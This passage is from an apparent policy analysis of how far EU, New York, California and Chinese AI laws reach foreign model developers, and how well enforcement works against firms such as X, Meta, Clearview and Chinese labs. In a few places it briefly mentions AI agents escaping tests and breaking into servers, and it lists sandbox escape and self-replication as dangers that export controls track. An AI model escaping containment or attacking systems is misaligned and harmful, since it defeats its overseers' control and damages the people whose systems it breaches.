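| Harm in the territory | China's Cybersecurity Law | An AI agent run from California breaks into a server in Shanghai |
| Origin of the technology | China's draft export controls | A firm in Hangzhou sends a model's weights to a customer in Dubai |

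A local subsidiary also makes any of these laws easier to enforce, because it gives officials an address and usually some assets.

### Supply to the EU market

The EU AI Act applies to every provider that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the provider is established (Article 2(1)(a)). Placing a model on the market means supplying it there for the first time in the course of a commercial activity, whether for money or free.

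Under the European Commission's guidelines (2025), a provider can place a model on the market through, for example, an API, a cloud service, a public download site, a copy on a customer's own machines, or a chatbot or mobile app that contains the model. Internal use also counts if it is essential for providing a product or service to others or affects the rights of people in the EU. The rules would therefore cover an American firm that never sold its model but used it to decide which Europeans could open an account.

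The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the European Commission will base its enforcement on them, so a firm that disagrees with them may have to challenge the Commission in court.

The Act reaches further for AI systems, the finished products built on models. Article 2(1)(c) covers foreign providers and users of a system if people use its output in the EU. The Act has no equivalent rule for general-purpose models. If a criminal used a model that was never available in Europe to attack a European hospital, the Act's duties for models wouldn't apply to its developer.

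Under Article 54, a provider outside the EU must appoint an authorised representative in the EU before it places a model on the market. (Providers of free, open-source models are exempt unless the model has systemic risk.) According to the online guide *Article 54 authorised representatives of providers of general purpose AI models*, the representative must:

- check that the provider has prepared its technical documentation and met its other obligations
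- keep copies of the documents for ten years
- give the AI Office information on request and help with investigations
- resign if it suspects that the provider is breaking the Act, and immediately tell the AI Office why

The last duty could give the AI Office an early warning, but probably not if the representative is the provider's own subsidiary. Having a representative also doesn't solve the problem of collecting a fine, since fines under Article 101 apply to the provider.

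No other European company has to check a foreign model before it enters the EU market. The AI Act gives importers and distributors duties for AI systems, but Freshfields notes that these roles don't exist for general-purpose models.

### Three cases under the EU rules

The simplest case is an American firm that sells API access to German companies. The firm is the provider, and it needs a representative before the first customer gets access. If the model has systemic risk, the firm also has the duties in Article 55. It can't avoid these duties by running the model or signing its contracts in the United States.

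Under the Commission's guidelines, a Chinese firm that posts a model's weights on a global site such as Hugging Face places the model on the EU market if people in the EU can download it. The provider is the firm, not the site that hosts the model. A university laboratory might be able to argue that a free upload isn't a commercial activity, but that argument would be hard to believe from a company that sells access to the same model.

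The most capable Chinese models would probably come under the systemic-risk rules as well. The newsletter ChinaTalk (2026), using estimates from Epoch AI, puts the largest training runs for Chinese models at roughly 2 × 10^25 FLOP, twice the EU threshold. The developer of such a model would need a representative in the EU and a full risk-management process, even if it released the model under an open licence. Deleting the model files later would do little to remove these obligations, because the developer would already have placed the model on the EU market.

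The hardest case is an American firm that wants to avoid the Act and does not offer its model in Europe. Suppose a Dutch company gets access to the model through its New York office, builds it into accounting software and sells the software in the Netherlands. By default, the Commission considers the model to be on the EU market once the software is, and it considers the American firm to be the model's provider.

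The American firm can avoid this only if it has excluded the EU "in a clear and unequivocal way", including for products that other companies intend to sell there. A line in the terms of service saying that the model "may not be available in all regions" probably wouldn't be enough. An explicit ban on using the model in products for the EU should be enough, though the firm's case would be weaker if it knew about the Dutch software and kept taking the company's money.

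If the exclusion works, the Commission treats the Dutch company as the model's provider. The company would then have to document training it didn't carry out and, if the model had systemic risk, evaluate and secure a model whose weights it had never seen. In practice, it would have to switch to another model.

The Dutch company could also challenge the Commission's reading, because Article 3(3) defines a provider as someone who develops a model or has one developed, and the company did neither. If a court agreed, the model would be in use in Europe with nobody responsible for the provider's duties. The Commission's reading avoids that gap but seems to stretch the definition.

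### New York and California

New York's RAISE Act applies to frontier models "developed, deployed, or operating" wholly or partly in the state, and the National Law Review notes that having headquarters elsewhere doesn't exempt a company. Each of these terms could cover a Chinese developer. If the developer did some of the training at a research office in Manhattan, the model would be partly "developed" in New York. Selling access to New Yorkers would probably count as deploying it there.

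"Operating" is the broadest of the three terms because it describes what the model does, wherever its developer is. If a New York company downloaded a Chinese open-weight model and ran it on a server in Albany, the model would, on a literal reading, be operating in the state, even if the developer didn't know the company existed.

Under the US Constitution, a state court can hear a case against an outside company only if the company has sufficient ties to the state. Customers and offices there are such ties, but a download by someone with no other connection to the company is a weak one, so a court might not hear a case based on downloads alone.

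Unlike New York's law, California's SB 53 has no territorial test. It defines a frontier developer by the model it trains, without saying where, so the state's power over a foreign developer depends on general legal rules. A company based in California can be sued there over almost anything, but one based elsewhere can usually be sued there only over matters connected with its activities in the state. California's courts also presume that the state's laws don't apply to conduct entirely outside the state unless the legislature says so.

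A Chinese developer with paying customers in California would probably satisfy these rules, at least for the duty to publish a transparency report when releasing a model. Chinese companies are building such ties. Z.ai, for example, offers its models through Amazon's cloud service, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026).

An online company can also be sued in California without singling out the state. In *Briskin v. Shopify* (2025), a federal appeals court allowed a Californian to sue an out-of-state company there for collecting data from his phone, even though the company treated Californians like everyone else. A developer that only posts model weights for free download on a global site has a better argument that it did nothing in California.

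For now, whether either state's law covers a Chinese developer depends more on training compute than on location. As of 20 October 2026, no released Chinese model was estimated to have passed the threshold of 10^26 FLOP, so neither law appeared to cover any of them. The largest had used about a fifth of that by the same estimates. If training compute kept growing at its past rate of four- to five-fold a year, a Chinese developer would reach the threshold in about a year, though a shortage of chips may slow this.

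If Alibaba trained a model that large, it would almost certainly be a large frontier developer, because its online shopping revenue would count even if its AI unit earned little.

### Foreign services and foreign attacks in Chinese law

China's 2023 measures also cover services that a company offers to the mainland public from abroad. An American company that wanted to offer its chatbot there would have to meet the same content rules and complete the same filing as a Chinese company.

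Under Article 20 of the measures, if a foreign service breaks the rules, the CAC must notify the relevant organisations, such as network operators, so that they can take technical or other action against it. They can block the service without the developer's cooperation and without finding any of its assets, which makes blocking much more reliable than fining a company abroad. But blocking protects China only from harm the service does to users there. It doesn't make the developer test its model or stop the model from causing harm elsewhere.

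China's Cybersecurity Law applies to conduct abroad on the basis of harm. Before 2026, its provision on foreign conduct covered attacks and other activities that targeted China's critical infrastructure and had grave consequences. According to the Library of Congress, Article 77 of the amended law now covers any activity abroad that endangers China's cybersecurity. If the consequences are grave, the Ministry of Public Security and other authorities can freeze assets or impose other sanctions. The law firm Linklaters (2025) compares this with provisions in China's data laws that already let authorities pursue people overseas.

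Article 77 could apply to an incident like the attack on Hugging Face. If an American developer's agents escaped a test and broke into a Chinese company's servers, Chinese authorities could argue that the developer had endangered China's cybersecurity, whether or not it sold anything there. The developer might respond that it hadn't meant to attack anyone, but the Library of Congress's summary of the article doesn't mention intent. The article doesn't require developers to contain their tests, so it mainly gives China a way to respond after an attack.

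### China's draft controls on AI exports

China's latest proposal would restrict technology exports. On 16 October 2026, the commerce ministry (MOFCOM) and the science ministry proposed adding 40 technologies to China's list of prohibited and restricted exports in *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号 就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》公开征求意见并对相关技术出口实施临时登记管理* (2026). Of these, 23 concern AI and the rest biomedicine and solar power. According to the Chinese law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal's *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026), six of the AI entries would ban exports and 17 would require a licence.

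The entry on frontier models covers their core technology. This includes the weights, the source code, the architecture, key checkpoints (versions saved partway through training), and methods for making training or use more efficient. According to the law firm Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026), a company would need a licence if the model met any one of three conditions at the time of export:

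- its training used at least 10^26 FLOP
- it has at least 2 trillion parameters
- it ranks in the global top ten in certain capabilities

A model trained on ordinary data could also need a licence. A Bloomberg report in The Straits Times suggests that the second and third conditions apply only to models trained on "important data", a legal category of sensitive information, but Akin's account shows that those models have a separate entry.

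The first condition uses the same number as California, but the second will matter sooner. ChinaTalk lists four Chinese models with more than 2 trillion parameters, including Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B. By Alibaba's naming convention, the latter has 2.4 trillion parameters but uses only 95 billion of them for each token. The simple formula for training compute shows how much text it would take to reach 10^26 FLOP:

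10^26 ÷ (6 × 9.5 × 10^10) ≈ 1.75 × 10^14 tokens, or 175 trillion

That is more than ten times the 15 trillion tokens in the earlier example of a model that crossed the EU threshold. A compute threshold alone could therefore miss many of China's best models. A developer could also stay below the parameter threshold by designing a model with 1.9 trillion parameters.

The top-ten condition is the least predictable. The draft doesn't name a ranking body, and ChinaTalk reports that the possible measures include overall performance, usage, training efficiency and safety. A model could apparently need an export licence because it ranked among the world's ten safest, even though the government defends the rule on safety grounds.

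The condition could also cover software that isn't a model, according to Alex Colville, an analyst at the think tank ASPI. Four days after the announcement, DeepSeek published DeepInfer, which helps models run more efficiently. The draft might cover DeepInfer because it supports a DeepSeek model that ranked first for use on the platform OpenRouter.

### Bans, licences and registration

The proposed treatment depends heavily on how the technology leaves China:

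| What the company does | Proposed treatment |
|---|---|
| Offers a restricted model abroad through an API, app or website | No export licence |
| Exports AI technology that is already public | No export licence |
| Publishes the weights of a restricted model | Automatic licence |
| Runs a restricted model on its own cloud abroad | Automatic licence may be available |
| Installs a restricted model on a foreign customer's servers | Ordinary licence |
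| Exports technology on the prohibited list | Ban |

The ministry says that automatic licences would let companies export almost as soon as they report, according to its answers to journalists, reproduced in IT之家's *商务部回应《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》拟增列人工智能等技术* (2026). Colville is less sure, because there is no procedure yet for granting them for technology. Automatic licences for imported goods usually take ten working days. He expects open releases to continue, but notes that the ministries would gain a way to delay or block them later. That seems right, since developers would have to apply even for a licence that is granted automatically.

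The rules were not yet in force in early December. The consultation closed on 15 November, and an article the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer posted on 3 December, *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026), still described them as a proposal.

However, one part has applied since 16 October. Until the final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies with MOFCOM beforehand, including exports that had started but weren't complete. They must register when they:

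- transfer ownership of the technology abroad
- license technology in China for use abroad
- transfer ownership or control of technology in China to a foreign party
- do anything else that MOFCOM specifies

Jincheng Tongda & Neal stress that registration is not a licence. The proposed exemptions are not yet in force. It is unclear whether a developer must register before publishing weights. The announcement doesn't mention this, but the form includes a question about exports made without a contract, which ChinaTalk thinks may refer to open-source releases.

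The third trigger could affect foreign companies that buy Chinese start-ups. In December 2025, Meta agreed to buy Manus, a Chinese developer of AI agents that had moved to Singapore, but the deal was reversed after a Chinese security review. ChinaTalk argues that similar deals would now need an export licence and that moving abroad wouldn't free a company from Chinese jurisdiction. This may overstate the rule's reach a little, since the trigger refers to technology in China. A start-up that had already moved all its code and staff abroad might be able to argue that the trigger doesn't apply, but one that still had engineers in Beijing probably couldn't.

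### How far the export controls are about safety

On safety, the ministry argues that attackers could use some of these technologies against critical infrastructure, defence and government systems. It also says export controls would help keep AI under human control, according to Global Times' *China’s proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety*.

Some of the proposed bans fit this argument well, such as the one on AI that writes malicious code and adapts it to avoid detection. Colville's summary of the thresholds includes escaping a sandbox (an isolated test environment) and self-replication, two of the dangers that China's voluntary frameworks describe. Exporters must decide for themselves whether their technology is on the list, so a company with a strong hacking model would need to know how well the model performs on these measures. That could encourage testing that the filing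 system doesn't require. But the controls apply only to exports, so a company could develop and use the same technology inside China without breaking them.

The licences for frontier models look more like industrial policy. ChinaTalk sees the controls on models, chips and computing clusters as mainly protecting intellectual property, and the treatment of open weights supports this view. Exempting API access can be justified on safety grounds, because the developer keeps control of the model. But publishing the weights, which gives up that control, would get an automatic licence, while installing the same model for one known foreign customer could require an ordinary one. A rule written mainly to prevent misuse would probably be stricter about publishing the weights than about installing the model for a known customer.

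China's export controls could also hinder European supervision. The Commission can demand a model's source code and internal versions for an evaluation, and a Chinese developer that sent them might be exporting restricted technology. The exemption for published weights would not cover unpublished checkpoints or training code. The ministry's list of cases eligible for automatic licences doesn't include disclosure to a foreign regulator. A developer could therefore need the Chinese government's permission to comply with the Commission's request, and risk an EU fine if the permission came late or not at all.

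## Whether developers outside Europe comply with EU rules

The AI Act applies to almost any firm that supplies a general-purpose model in the EU, including firms based elsewhere. The European Commission can't seize servers in San Francisco or bank accounts in Hangzhou, so its power to make foreign firms comply depends mostly on what they own in Europe or hope to earn there.

### What a developer could lose

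Revenue usually matters most. The developer in the earlier examples has an annual turnover of 40 billion, a quarter of it from the EU. If it keeps 20% of its EU turnover as profit, it earns 2 billion a year there. Even if it spent 100 million a year on complying with the Act and expected to pay the maximum fine of 1.2 billion every year, it would still make 700 million a year by staying. A Chinese laboratory that gives its models away and has few paying customers in Europe has much less to lose.

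The Commission can collect a fine more easily from a developer that has assets in Europe. Under the EU's treaties, national courts enforce Commission fines through their ordinary procedures, so the Commission could pursue the developer's European bank accounts or money owed by its European customers. This is harder if a separate subsidiary holds the assets, because the fine applies to the model's provider. If the developer has staff in Europe, officials can also question them.

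Business customers can also press developers to comply. A European company that builds a product on a model needs the provider's documentation to meet its own legal duties, and it could lose the product if the Commission withdrew the model, so it has good reason to ask for proof of compliance before signing a contract. Reputation probably matters less, since few people consider a developer's risk assessments when choosing a chatbot.

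### The Brussels effect

Companies sometimes follow EU rules in the rest of the world too. Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, named this the Brussels effect in *The Brussels Effect* (2012). In a later interview, *The European Union in a globalised world* (2021), she distinguishes a de facto effect, in which companies adopt EU standards globally because it suits them, from a de jure effect, in which other governments copy EU law. The de facto effect needs five conditions:

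- **A large market:** companies can't afford to give up its consumers.
- **Regulatory capacity:** the jurisdiction has institutions able to write and enforce rules.
- **Political will:** it chooses strict rules.
- **Inelastic targets:** the people or things it regulates can't easily move away. Consumers stay where they are, while capital can go elsewhere.
- **Non-divisibility:** companies find it impractical or unprofitable to keep separate versions for different markets.

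Siegmann and Anderljung (2022) applied this theory to AI in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*. They separated a company's decision to stay in the EU from its decision to offer the EU version elsewhere. They expected a de facto effect for some high-risk systems, such as medical devices, and thought one was possible for the large models behind many products. But they worked from the Commission's 2021 draft, which had no specific rules for general-purpose models.

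The Act as adopted meets some of Bradford's conditions well. The EU market is large, and a developer can't avoid the duties by moving its servers, because they follow from supplying Europeans. The EU's rules are also stricter than the American state laws in most respects. Of the first four conditions, the EU meets regulatory capacity least well, because the AI Office's safety unit has only about 40 people.

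### Whether a developer can keep a separate EU version

Non-divisibility is harder to judge, because some safety work applies to the model itself and some only to the service around it. Siegmann and Anderljung call a change near the start of development "early forking". The earlier the EU version has to split from the non-EU version, the more it costs to maintain both.

| Safety work | Can the developer limit it to the EU? |
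|---|---|
| Protecting the weights from theft | Hardly, if the same weights serve every market |
| Testing for dangerous capabilities | No, the results describe the model everywhere |
| Removing dangerous material from the training data | Only by training a second model |
| Filters and checks on customers | Yes, by customer location |
| Reports to the AI Office | Yes |
| Launch date | Yes |

The imagined model that took 2.7 × 10^25 FLOP to train shows the difference in cost. Training it took about 48 days on 16,384 chips. At an assumed $2 per chip per hour, a second version trained from scratch on different data would cost:

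16,384 × 24 × 48 × $2 ≈ $38 million

That excludes staff, failed experiments and a second round of tests. A filter that applies only to European accounts would cost far less. Tesla similarly used a software update to reduce Autopilot's functions in Europe to meet new rules, and left its cars elsewhere unchanged.

The EU can therefore expect its rules on testing and security to improve a developer's practice worldwide, but its rules on safeguards may not. A developer can also make the most important decision, whether to release a model, separately for each market. If it finds the risk unacceptable under the Code, it could keep the model out of Europe and sell it in the United States, but Europeans would still be exposed to attacks made with the American version.

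Bradford argues that some companies follow one standard everywhere, even when they could sell different versions in different markets, because they don't want to suggest that they value other customers less than Europeans. This concern could influence a developer that markets itself on safety, but it would do little to restrain one that advertises having fewer restrictions.

### Who signed the Code

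As of September 2026, the European Commission listed 21 companies that had signed the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft and OpenAI, as well as Europe's Mistral AI and Aleph Alpha. Most of the leading American developers have therefore accepted the EU's process, at least formally.

Elon Musk's xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, as Reuters' *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025) reported. xAI must show by other means that it meets the Act's requirements on transparency and copyright. The company said that it supported AI safety but considered the copyright provisions an overreach.

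Meta refused to sign any of the EU's code of practice. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, said in July 2025 that the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the AI Act. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* that signatories could expect less scrutiny and smaller fines, so Meta may face more scrutiny and larger fines than companies that signed.

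Signing is only modest evidence of good practice, though. In July 2025, xAI signed the safety chapter, which calls for enough staff to manage risk. Yet internal documents reportedly showed that the safety team for its chatbot, Grok, had only two or three people for most of that year (Vergnolle, 2026, *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*).

None of the major Chinese developers, such as Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek, is on the list, and little is known about whether they comply in other ways. The Commission has sent questions to several Chinese firms, but their answers aren't public. DeepSeek's record with another EU law isn't encouraging. In January 2025, Italy's data-protection authority restricted its chatbot after the company replied that it didn't operate in Italy and that European law didn't apply to it.

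Alibaba may be easier for the EU to influence because it also owns AliExpress, an online marketplace with many European customers. The Commission has fined AliExpress €550 million under the Digital Services Act (DSA). Alibaba therefore has reason to take EU law into account, even if its AI unit earns little in Europe.

### Models and products withheld from Europe

Developers sometimes adapt to EU law by launching later or not at all. *Zašto Europa kaska za SAD-om?*, a Croatian article from tportal, reports on a GovAI study of 375 language-model releases between June 2018 and May 2026. The study found that companies such as Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic delayed or withheld at least 11% of releases in the EU and 7% in the United Kingdom, relative to the United States. Regulation was the main cause in 56 of the 68 cases GovAI counted.

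Meta delayed or withheld 26% of its releases in the EU, the highest rate among the developers compared. Anthropic's web app for Claude 3 Opus reached the EU 71 days late. Models that handle images, audio or video faced more obstacles than text models did.

These delays are weak evidence about the AI Act. The main obstacle was data-protection law, as Euronews' *Data protection rules slow LLM rollout in Europe, study says* (2026) indicates, and the study ended before the Commission could enforce the Act's rules for general-purpose models. The comparison with Britain is still useful, because Britain kept a similar data-protection law after leaving the EU. GovAI attributes the EU's higher rate to more aggressive enforcement and slower guidance on how the law applies to language models. If that is right, the AI Office could prevent some delays under the AI Act by explaining early what it expects.

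A company can withhold a product in the EU on some devices and release it on others. In June 2026, Apple said that its new assistant, Siri AI, wouldn't launch on iPhones or iPads in the EU but would be available there on Macs, according to Business Standard's *Regulators refusing to engage*. Apple blamed the Digital Markets Act, a competition law, and said the Commission had rejected all its proposals for a European version. The Commission may see the dispute differently, but Apple clearly thought it could keep a major product from many Europeans without leaving the market.

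Meta has used licences to similar effect. When it released the Llama 3.2 models in 2024, it denied people and companies based in the EU the right to use the versions that could process images. But the restriction didn't apply to end users of products that contained those models. Under the Commission's later guidelines, that exception might be enough for a model to count as placed on the EU market.

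### One safety framework for several laws

Developers' safety frameworks are better evidence of shared practice. The EU's Code and SB 53 both rely on these frameworks, so a company can use the same tests, thresholds and security measures for both, then add anything else each one requires.

Anthropic has taken roughly this approach. In December 2025 it published a Frontier Compliance Framework, which it said it would use to comply with SB 53 and other regulatory requirements. It kept its older Responsible Scaling Policy as a separate, voluntary document. OpenAI has likewise explained how its existing safety work matches the Code.

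Some developers published frameworks in 2023, before the Code existed, so the EU is not responsible for all of this. Its contribution is easier to see in requirements that American law lacks, such as regular model reports to a regulator. These are also the requirements that a developer can most easily follow only in Europe.

Few governments have copied the AI Act itself. CEPA, an American think tank, found that Peru had adopted similar laws and that only Canada and Brazil were drafting comparable frameworks. *Brussels effect or experimentalism?* (Crum, 2025) contrasts the Brussels effect with a theory in which the Act is one approach among several and regulators learn from each other. The second theory fits frontier safety better so far, since California's law uses the same basic tool as the Act but with much lighter supervision.

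### X and the limits of a fine

X, Musk's social network, has a large European business but has resisted the Commission. In December 2025 the Commission fined it €120 million, the first fine under the Digital Services Act, over its blue checkmarks, its advertising transparency and researchers' access to data.

X appealed to the EU's General Court in February 2026, alleging "grave procedural errors" and bias, according to TAG24's *Elon Musk's X appeals EU's 120-million-euro fine over alleged online content violations*. But it also proposed changes to fix the breaches, which the Commission accepted on 15 July, according to Satellifacts' *DSA : Bruxelles accepte les mesures correctives du réseau social X* (2026). The court doesn't appear to have ruled yet. An appeal doesn't normally suspend a Commission fine, so X should have had to pay it provisionally or provide a bank guarantee.

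For safety, X's changes matter more than the fine. The Commission obtained them within about eight months of fining X, but it had opened the case two years before the fine.

In late 2025 and early 2026, X's users could use Grok to undress real people in photographs, including children. Vergnolle writes that Grok produced at least 23,000 images of child sexual abuse this way. In January 2026, according to The Brussels Times, the Commission opened an investigation into whether X had assessed and reduced Grok's risks before deploying it in the EU. The Commission also extended an older case to cover X's new recommendation system, which uses Grok.

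The investigation still had no outcome on 3 December. Vergnolle found that none of X's three annual risk reports mentioned Grok, although in her view Grok was either part of X or connected closely enough for the DSA to require an assessment. She points out that few kinds of content are as clearly illegal as this. If the Commission needs more than ten months for such a case, it will probably need longer for a dispute over whether a model's hacking tests were adequate.

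### Clearview and fines that nobody collects

A company that does no business in Europe can ignore regulators there. Clearview AI, an American firm, built a facial-recognition database from billions of photographs copied from the internet. Data-protection authorities in Italy, Greece and France each fined it €20 million in 2022. France added €5.2 million in 2023 because Clearview hadn't complied, and the Dutch authority imposed another €30.5 million in 2024. Clearview doesn't appear to have paid any of these penalties, which total almost €96 million.

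The company said that it had no offices or customers in the EU, that European data-protection law didn't apply to it and that the Dutch fine was unenforceable. The fine probably is unenforceable in practice, because American courts generally refuse to enforce other countries' fines. European authorities therefore need to find assets in Europe to seize.

The Dutch authority said in 2024 that it would investigate whether it could hold Clearview's directors personally liable. In October 2025, the privacy group noyb filed a criminal complaint in Austria against the company and its managers. A conviction could make it risky for the managers to travel to Europe. Under the AI Act, the Commission cannot make a comparable threat against a model developer's managers.

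Large American developers resemble X more than Clearview, because they earn a lot of money in Europe. The closest equivalent to Clearview would be a laboratory that posts its model's weights online and sells nothing in the EU. The Commission could fine the laboratory and order it to withdraw the model, but the laboratory might pay nothing, and copies already downloaded would keep working. The Commission might have more success asking the sites that host the model to remove it.

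### American pressure

The US government has objected to EU technology rules for years, but under President Trump it has backed its objections with threats. In August 2025, Trump threatened tariffs and limits on chip exports against countries whose digital taxes or rules he considered discriminatory. Bertuzzi reported that the administration accused the Commission that month of forcing American companies to sign the Code.

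The dispute escalated after the fine against X. In December 2025, the US Trade Representative threatened fees and restrictions on European service companies and named Mistral as a possible target. The State Department also barred Thierry Breton, a former commissioner who had championed the DSA, from entering the United States.

On 24 September 2026, the US Justice Department announced that it had applied to support X's appeal. It accused the Commission of trying to regulate American companies "not present or operating within its jurisdiction" (Cook and Chan, 2026, *EU vows to defend its stand against X*). This is a strange description of X, which has its EU establishment in Ireland, though it may refer to related companies in the United States. If the court accepted a broad version of the argument, the ruling could also make the AI Act harder to apply to foreign developers.

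Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier responded that the EU had a "sovereign right" to make laws to protect its citizens and that the Commission would defend its decision in court. He didn't expect the case to affect talks on tariffs.

### Whether pressure has softened enforcement

The Commission has continued to act against American companies in 2026, but mostly without fines:

| Company | Matter | Position in early December 2026 |
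|---|---|---|
| X | Grok | Under investigation since January |
| Meta | Rival AI assistants on WhatsApp | Interim order to restore free access |
| Meta | Scam advertisements | Preliminary finding of a breach |
| Meta | Reporting of illegal content | Closed after Meta made commitments |
| OpenAI and Anthropic | Escaped AI agents | Formal proceedings planned |

In June, the Commission ordered Meta to give rival AI chatbots free access to WhatsApp, as AFP reported in *EU orders Meta to open WhatsApp to rival AI chatbots for free* (2026). This is the strongest evidence that the Commission will still confront a large American firm. The order can last up to three years while the Commission investigates, according to MLex's *Meta's interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission*. But it rests on competition law, which the Commission has decades of experience enforcing.

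The pattern of DSA fines looks more like caution. According to inSüdthüringen's *Soziale Medien*, a German news report, the Commission has made preliminary findings of a breach in 20 cases but has fined only three companies. It fined X €120 million, and later fined the Chinese marketplaces Temu (€200 million) and AliExpress (€550 million). Chinese companies therefore account for €750 million of the €870 million in fines.

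The Commission may have had stronger evidence against the marketplaces, so this doesn't prove that it is sparing American firms. It says that its decisions have to survive in court and that it wants better services more than fines. Its first case against X, opened in December 2023, was also moving slowly before Trump returned to office. The evidence fits the claim that American pressure makes the Commission more careful about the timing and size of penalties better than the claim that it has stopped enforcing the rules.

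American pressure could also change the legislation itself. In 2025, CEPA asked whether calls to pause the AI Act were a "Washington effect", but noted that the new Commission had its own commitment to competitiveness and simpler rules. American pressure doesn't explain the EU's postponement of the high-risk rules well, because the EU left the rules for general-purpose models in place. Those rules fall heavily on large American developers, so they would have been the obvious ones to postpone if American pressure had been the main reason.
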